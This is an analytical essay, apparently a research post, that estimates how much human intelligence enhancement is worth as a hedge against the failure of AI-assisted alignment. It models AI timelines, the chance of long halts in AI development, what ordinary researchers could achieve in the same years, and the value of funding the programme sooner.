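Enhancement pays off as a hedge only if AI-assisted alignment fails, enhanced researchers finish before the deadline, and they solve a problem that nobody else would have solved in the same years. Its value is the product of three probabilities:

P(AI assistance fails) × P(enough time | fails) × P(only enhanced researchers succeed | fails, enough time)

"Fails" means that AI-assisted alignment would fail if development ran at full speed, so a future still counts as a failure even if a halt prevents the disaster. Nobody knows any of these probabilities, so every input below is illustrative, including those taken from someone's forecast.

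### Fast and slow futures

Suppose 70 percent of futures are fast, with a yearly hazard rate of 20 percent, and 30 percent are slow, with a rate of 3 percent. Suppose also that AI assistance fails in 60 percent of the fast futures but only 30 percent of the slow ones, where people have longer to catch mistakes, and that a strong enhancement method is ready in five years. In Benson-Tilsen's 2022 model, enhanced researchers then finish in time in about 26 percent of slow futures and 1 in 10,000 fast ones. Finally, suppose that in 5 percent of the fast futures where AI assistance fails, a halt to AI development starts before the deadline and lasts until the enhanced researchers have finished. The reasons for these assumptions are under "Which failures of AI-assisted alignment leave decades", "How long it takes to produce enhanced researchers" and "Whether AI development could be held back long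 enough".

| Out of 1,000 futures | Fast | Slow | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| AI assistance fails | 420 | 90 | 510 |
| It fails, and enhancement is in time without restraint | 0.04 | 23 | 23 |
| It fails, and only a long halt lets enhancement arrive in time | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Slow futures make up 30 percent of all futures but only 18 percent of those in which AI assistance fails. Without restraint, enhancement arrives in time in 7.8 percent of all futures and 4.6 percent of the failures. The chance that AI assistance fails and enhancement arrives in time is 2.3 percent. If AI assistance failed equally often in fast and slow futures, with the same overall failure rate of 51 percent, that chance would be 4.0 percent. The link between failure and speed therefore reduces the hedge's value without restraint by about two-fifths.

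Restraint adds 2.1 percentage points, nearly doubling the total to 4.4. A long halt could also happen in slow futures, but giving it the same 5 percent chance there adds only 0.3 points, because those futures contain fewer failures and enhancement already arrives in time in a quarter of them.

### Which inputs matter most

The hedge's value depends heavily on the share of slow futures, and forecasters disagree about that share. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the panel's median forecasts give a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it comes by 2065. Multiplying these gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, a hazard rate of roughly 2 percent a year, which would make almost every future slow.

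The AI Futures Project holds nearly the opposite view. Lifland and colleagues reported that in August Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, gave an 80 percent chance that AI would automate coding by the start of 2035 if nobody slowed it down. The remaining 20 percent is consistent with slow futures making up 10 to 20 percent of the total. Halstead made this forecast before METR's report on Anthropic, after which Lifland and colleagues all came to expect fully automated AI researchers in 2027.

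These two views give very different values. Suppose there is no restraint and AI assistance fails in 30 percent of futures. If every future had a 2 percent hazard rate, enhancement would be both needed and in time in 12 percent of futures. If every future were fast, the figure would be 0.006 percent. The 30 percent share of slow futures used above is a compromise, and may be too high. Todd found that over the past 18 months, someone could have forecast fairly well by taking what company leaders predicted for six months ahead and expecting it in six to eighteen months.

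The table below changes one assumption at a time. The middle columns show the percentage of all futures with both a failure and enough time. Each figure is rounded separately.

| Change | Slow share of failures | Enough time without restraint | Added by a long halt | Share that needs the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Slow futures are 10% of the total | 5% | 0.8 | 2.7 | 78% |
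| Slow futures are 50% of the total | 33% | 3.9 | 1.5 | 28% |
| AI assistance fails in 75% of fast futures and 7% of slow ones | 4% | 0.5 | 2.6 | 83% |
| AI assistance fails in 90% of both | 30% | 7.0 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Hazard rate in slow futures is 1% | 18% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 27% |
| Hazard rate in slow futures is 5% | 18% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 69% |
| Hazard rate in fast futures is 10% | 18% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 43% |
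| Method takes 15 years, so a long enough halt is only 3% likely | 18% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 42% |
| Enhanced people only have to judge AI research | 18% | 4.4 | 2.1 | 32% |

The failure rates of 75 and 7 percent in one row come from Greenblatt (2025). *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* estimates the risk of AI takeover under plans that differ in political support. The estimate is 7 percent with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort. The plans differ in effort as well as time, so the gap overstates the effect of time alone. But if the true gap between fast and slow futures were anywhere near that large, enhancement would almost never be both needed and ready in time without a halt.

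Halving the hazard rate in fast futures, by contrast, makes little difference. Even at a rate of 10 percent a year, enhancement arrives in time in only about 1 percent of those futures.

With the other original inputs unchanged, restraint supplies half of the total when slow futures are about 28 percent of all futures. If slow futures stay at 30 percent, restraint supplies half when the chance of a long enough halt is 5.5 percent. At a 5 percent chance of such a halt, it supplies more than half whenever failures in fast futures outnumber those in slow futures by more than about five to one. The original inputs give a ratio of 4.7 to one, so for someone who accepts them, the hedge is about half dependent on restraint. For someone with the AI Futures Project's timelines, it is mostly dependent on restraint.

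Enhanced people might also change the hazard rate. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that some of them would probably work on AI capabilities. But he thinks smarter developers would find it harder to ignore the danger, and that others would find it hard to keep building AGI if nearly all the people who were obviously smarter and better informed told them to stop. A change in the rate when the first enhanced children began research would have a modest effect, because most of the wait would already be over. If the rate in slow futures rose from 3 to 4 percent at that point, the 2.3 points without restraint would fall to 1.9. If the rate fell to 2 percent instead, the 2.3 points would rise to 2.8.

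### What other researchers would do with the same years

So far the calculation covers only whether enhanced researchers have time to finish. They might still fail, and ordinary researchers might have solved the problem anyway. Ordinary researchers can start now, so they will have had another 25 years by the time the first enhanced researchers begin work.

Suppose that, where there is enough time, enhanced researchers would succeed in 50 percent of cases and ordinary researchers in 20 percent. If enhanced researchers could also solve every problem that ordinary ones could, there are 30 percent of cases in which only enhanced researchers would succeed. The hedge then raises the chance of survival by 30 percent of 4.4 percentage points, or about 1.3 points.

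Twenty percent may be too low for ordinary researchers. A model by the economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that a few more years might be enough for them. In the model, three companies start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and try to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If a common rule limited how much computing power each company used to make AI more capable, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent.

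Most of the risk reduction in this model comes from extra time. If companies keep racing, making each one spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, five times the usual share, lowers the risk only to 54 percent. In the model, safety knowledge builds up steadily, and a year of research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. If that were true, about four extra years would solve most of the problem and leave little for enhanced researchers to do.

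But the steady progress is an assumption. Gan set the rate to match another scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which a safety regime cuts the risk to 40 percent. If safety research made no progress, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer. Benson-Tilsen thinks ordinary research is close to making no progress, which is why he works on enhancement. Someone who agrees with him might lower the ordinary researchers' chance from 20 percent to 5 percent, but should be wary of leaving the enhanced researchers' chance at 50 percent.

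The comparison probably also differs between fast and slow futures. Many failures in fast futures come from haste, and a long halt would fix those even without genetic enhancement. If ordinary researchers succeeded in 40 percent of the halted futures instead of 20, the hedge's value would fall from 1.3 points to 0.9. In slow futures, AI assistance has failed despite plenty of time, so the problem is more likely to be hard for everyone, perhaps including enhanced people.

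If enhanced researchers did no better than ordinary ones, the hedge would be worth nothing, however long the halt lasted.

### How restraint and enhancement affect each other

With the 50 and 20 percent success rates, enhancement and a better chance of a long halt each make the other more valuable. The table shows the percentage of all futures in which AI assistance fails, enhanced researchers would have enough time, and somebody then solves alignment.

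| Chance of a long enough halt in failing fast futures | Ordinary researchers alone | With enhanced researchers | Enhancement adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Raising the chance of a long halt from zero to 10 percent adds 0.8 points if only ordinary researchers use the time and 2.1 points if enhanced researchers use it too. A long halt and intelligence enhancement are therefore what economists call complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* raises the same issue with the question "We pause, and then what?"

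Even someone who expects no slow futures to help should not value the hedge at zero, because the halted fast futures alone are worth 0.6 points. If enhancement needs a halt that has only a 5 percent chance, it is worth a twentieth of what it would be if the halt were certain. That can still justify a cheap programme if the full benefit is large.

An enhancement programme could also change the chance of a long halt. If it raised that chance from 5 to 8 percent, the hedge would be worth 0.6 points more, an increase of about half. If it lowered the chance from 5 to 2 percent, the hedge would lose the same amount. About 0.25 points of that loss would come from what ordinary researchers could have achieved, and 0.38 from what enhancement would have added. The programme would still do more good than harm, but would be worth only about 0.7 points.

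Shorter restraint, such as the delay from 2030 to 2040 proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, helps mainly in slow futures. In the model, a ten-year halt starting now raises enhancement's chance of being in time from 26 to 35 percent in slow futures, but only from about 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 in fast ones. Even if such a halt were certain in every fast future, it would add only 0.03 percentage points to the chance that enhancement is both needed and in time.

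Ten years of restraint would make AI assistance less likely to fail. If it cut the failure rate in fast futures from 60 percent to Greenblatt's 7 percent, such failures would occur in 49 of 1,000 futures instead of 420, and the benefit of extending the halt for enhancement would shrink from 2.1 percentage points to about 0.2. A decade of restraint is therefore mostly a substitute for the hedge, while four or five decades would complement it. People who want restraint and people who want enhancement are natural allies only if they mean the longer restraint, or if they think ten more years wouldn't rescue AI assistance.

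A long halt also has downsides that the table leaves out. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying superintelligence lowers total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks. Nobody can tell in advance whether AI assistance will fail, so some halts would happen in futures where it would have succeeded. If 5 percent of those fast futures also had a 45-year halt, and other catastrophes ruined humanity's prospects at Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 percent a year, the loss would be about 0.06 points. That is much less than the 1.05 points that the same chance of a halt adds with enhanced researchers, but it doesn't include the people who would die of ordinary causes during the halt.

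### What an earlier start is worth

A funder can usually affect only how soon an enhancement programme happens, not whether it ever does. Benson-Tilsen's FAQ says that if there is only one long-term way out, reaching it a year earlier is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer. In the model, this is exactly right for any pause that starts now and ends before the first enhanced researchers begin work.

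Suppose the method arrives in five years instead of six. In slow futures, this raises the hedge's value by 0.02 percentage points. In fast futures, the halt can be a year shorter, which adds about 0.03 points if the halt has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year. The total is about 0.05 points. The shortest answer in *The benefit of intervening sooner* was a third to a half of a percentage point per year, or six to ten times as much. The estimate here is lower because it weights fast futures heavily, links failure to speed, and subtracts what ordinary researchers could do and enhanced ones couldn't.

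GeneSmith guesses that $50 million would speed up one approach by a year. If it brought the whole plan forward by a year, reducing the risk by one percentage point would cost about $1 billion. That is expensive compared with the figures from a constant 5 percent hazard rate, but still cheap for lowering the risk of extinction, provided that the next billion dollars would speed up the plan at about the same rate as the first $50 million.

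But raising the chance of a long enough halt from 5 to 6 percent would add 0.2 points if enhanced researchers were there to use the halt, as much as speeding up enhancement by four years. Nobody knows whether spending $200 million could raise the chance of a 45-year halt by a percentage point.

### What would change the estimate

If the deadline hadn't come by late 2031, the share of slow futures would rise from 30 to 53 percent, since most fast futures would already have reached it. The chance that enhancement would be both needed and in time without restraint would then be 4.1 percent, even if a strong method were still five years away. Better evidence might come by the end of 2028. If companies still depended on human researchers then, with no obvious slowdown in spending or deliberate restraint to explain it, the fast forecasts would look much weaker.

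A funder could wait for that evidence before paying for enhancement. With the original inputs, delaying the method by five years would reduce the hedge's value by about 0.24 percentage points. Waiting makes sense only if the money would do more good elsewhere in the meantime.

The failure rates are harder to observe because the important failures may be hidden. Developers could plant known flaws in alignment research written by AI and see whether reviewers find them, giving some reviewers a week and others six months. If reviewers with six months found many more flaws, speed and failure would be closely linked, and the hedge would depend more on restraint. If reviewers missed the same flaws however long they had, the failure rates in fast and slow futures should be more similar, and enhancement would look more useful.

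The most informative biological result would be healthy monkeys from heavily edited stem cells. But having the method in 5 years instead of 15 raises the chance that enhancement is needed and in time without restraint only from 1.7 to 2.3 percent. A treatment that clearly and lastingly made adults better at research would matter more. If it arrived in 15 years and trained researchers then needed the same 20 years on average to solve alignment, that chance would be 3.2 percent. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* doubts that the available ways of enhancing people will achieve much before AGI, or let them keep up with it for more than weeks or months afterwards. An adult method would therefore still have to arrive early enough for most of the work to be done before AGI.

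A binding limit on the speed of development that covers every leading company and both the United States and China would be evidence of restraint. The White House Accord doesn't count. Gan points out that its audits don't reduce what each company gains by speeding up, and that restraint by a single company achieves much less than a common rule. An agreement that survived a change of government in Washington would be better evidence than any number of signatures, because the hedge needs a halt to last for decades.

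Researchers could start testing the advantage of enhanced people now by giving the planted flaws to alignment researchers of different ability. The test would show whether the most able researchers find more of the flaws and agree more often about which proposals are sound. The results might not predict how well people far more able than anyone alive would do. But if ability made little difference even across today's range, it would be hard to defend the estimate that only enhanced researchers succeed in 30 percent of cases. Lowering that estimate to 10 percent would cut the hedge's value from 1.3 points to 0.4.
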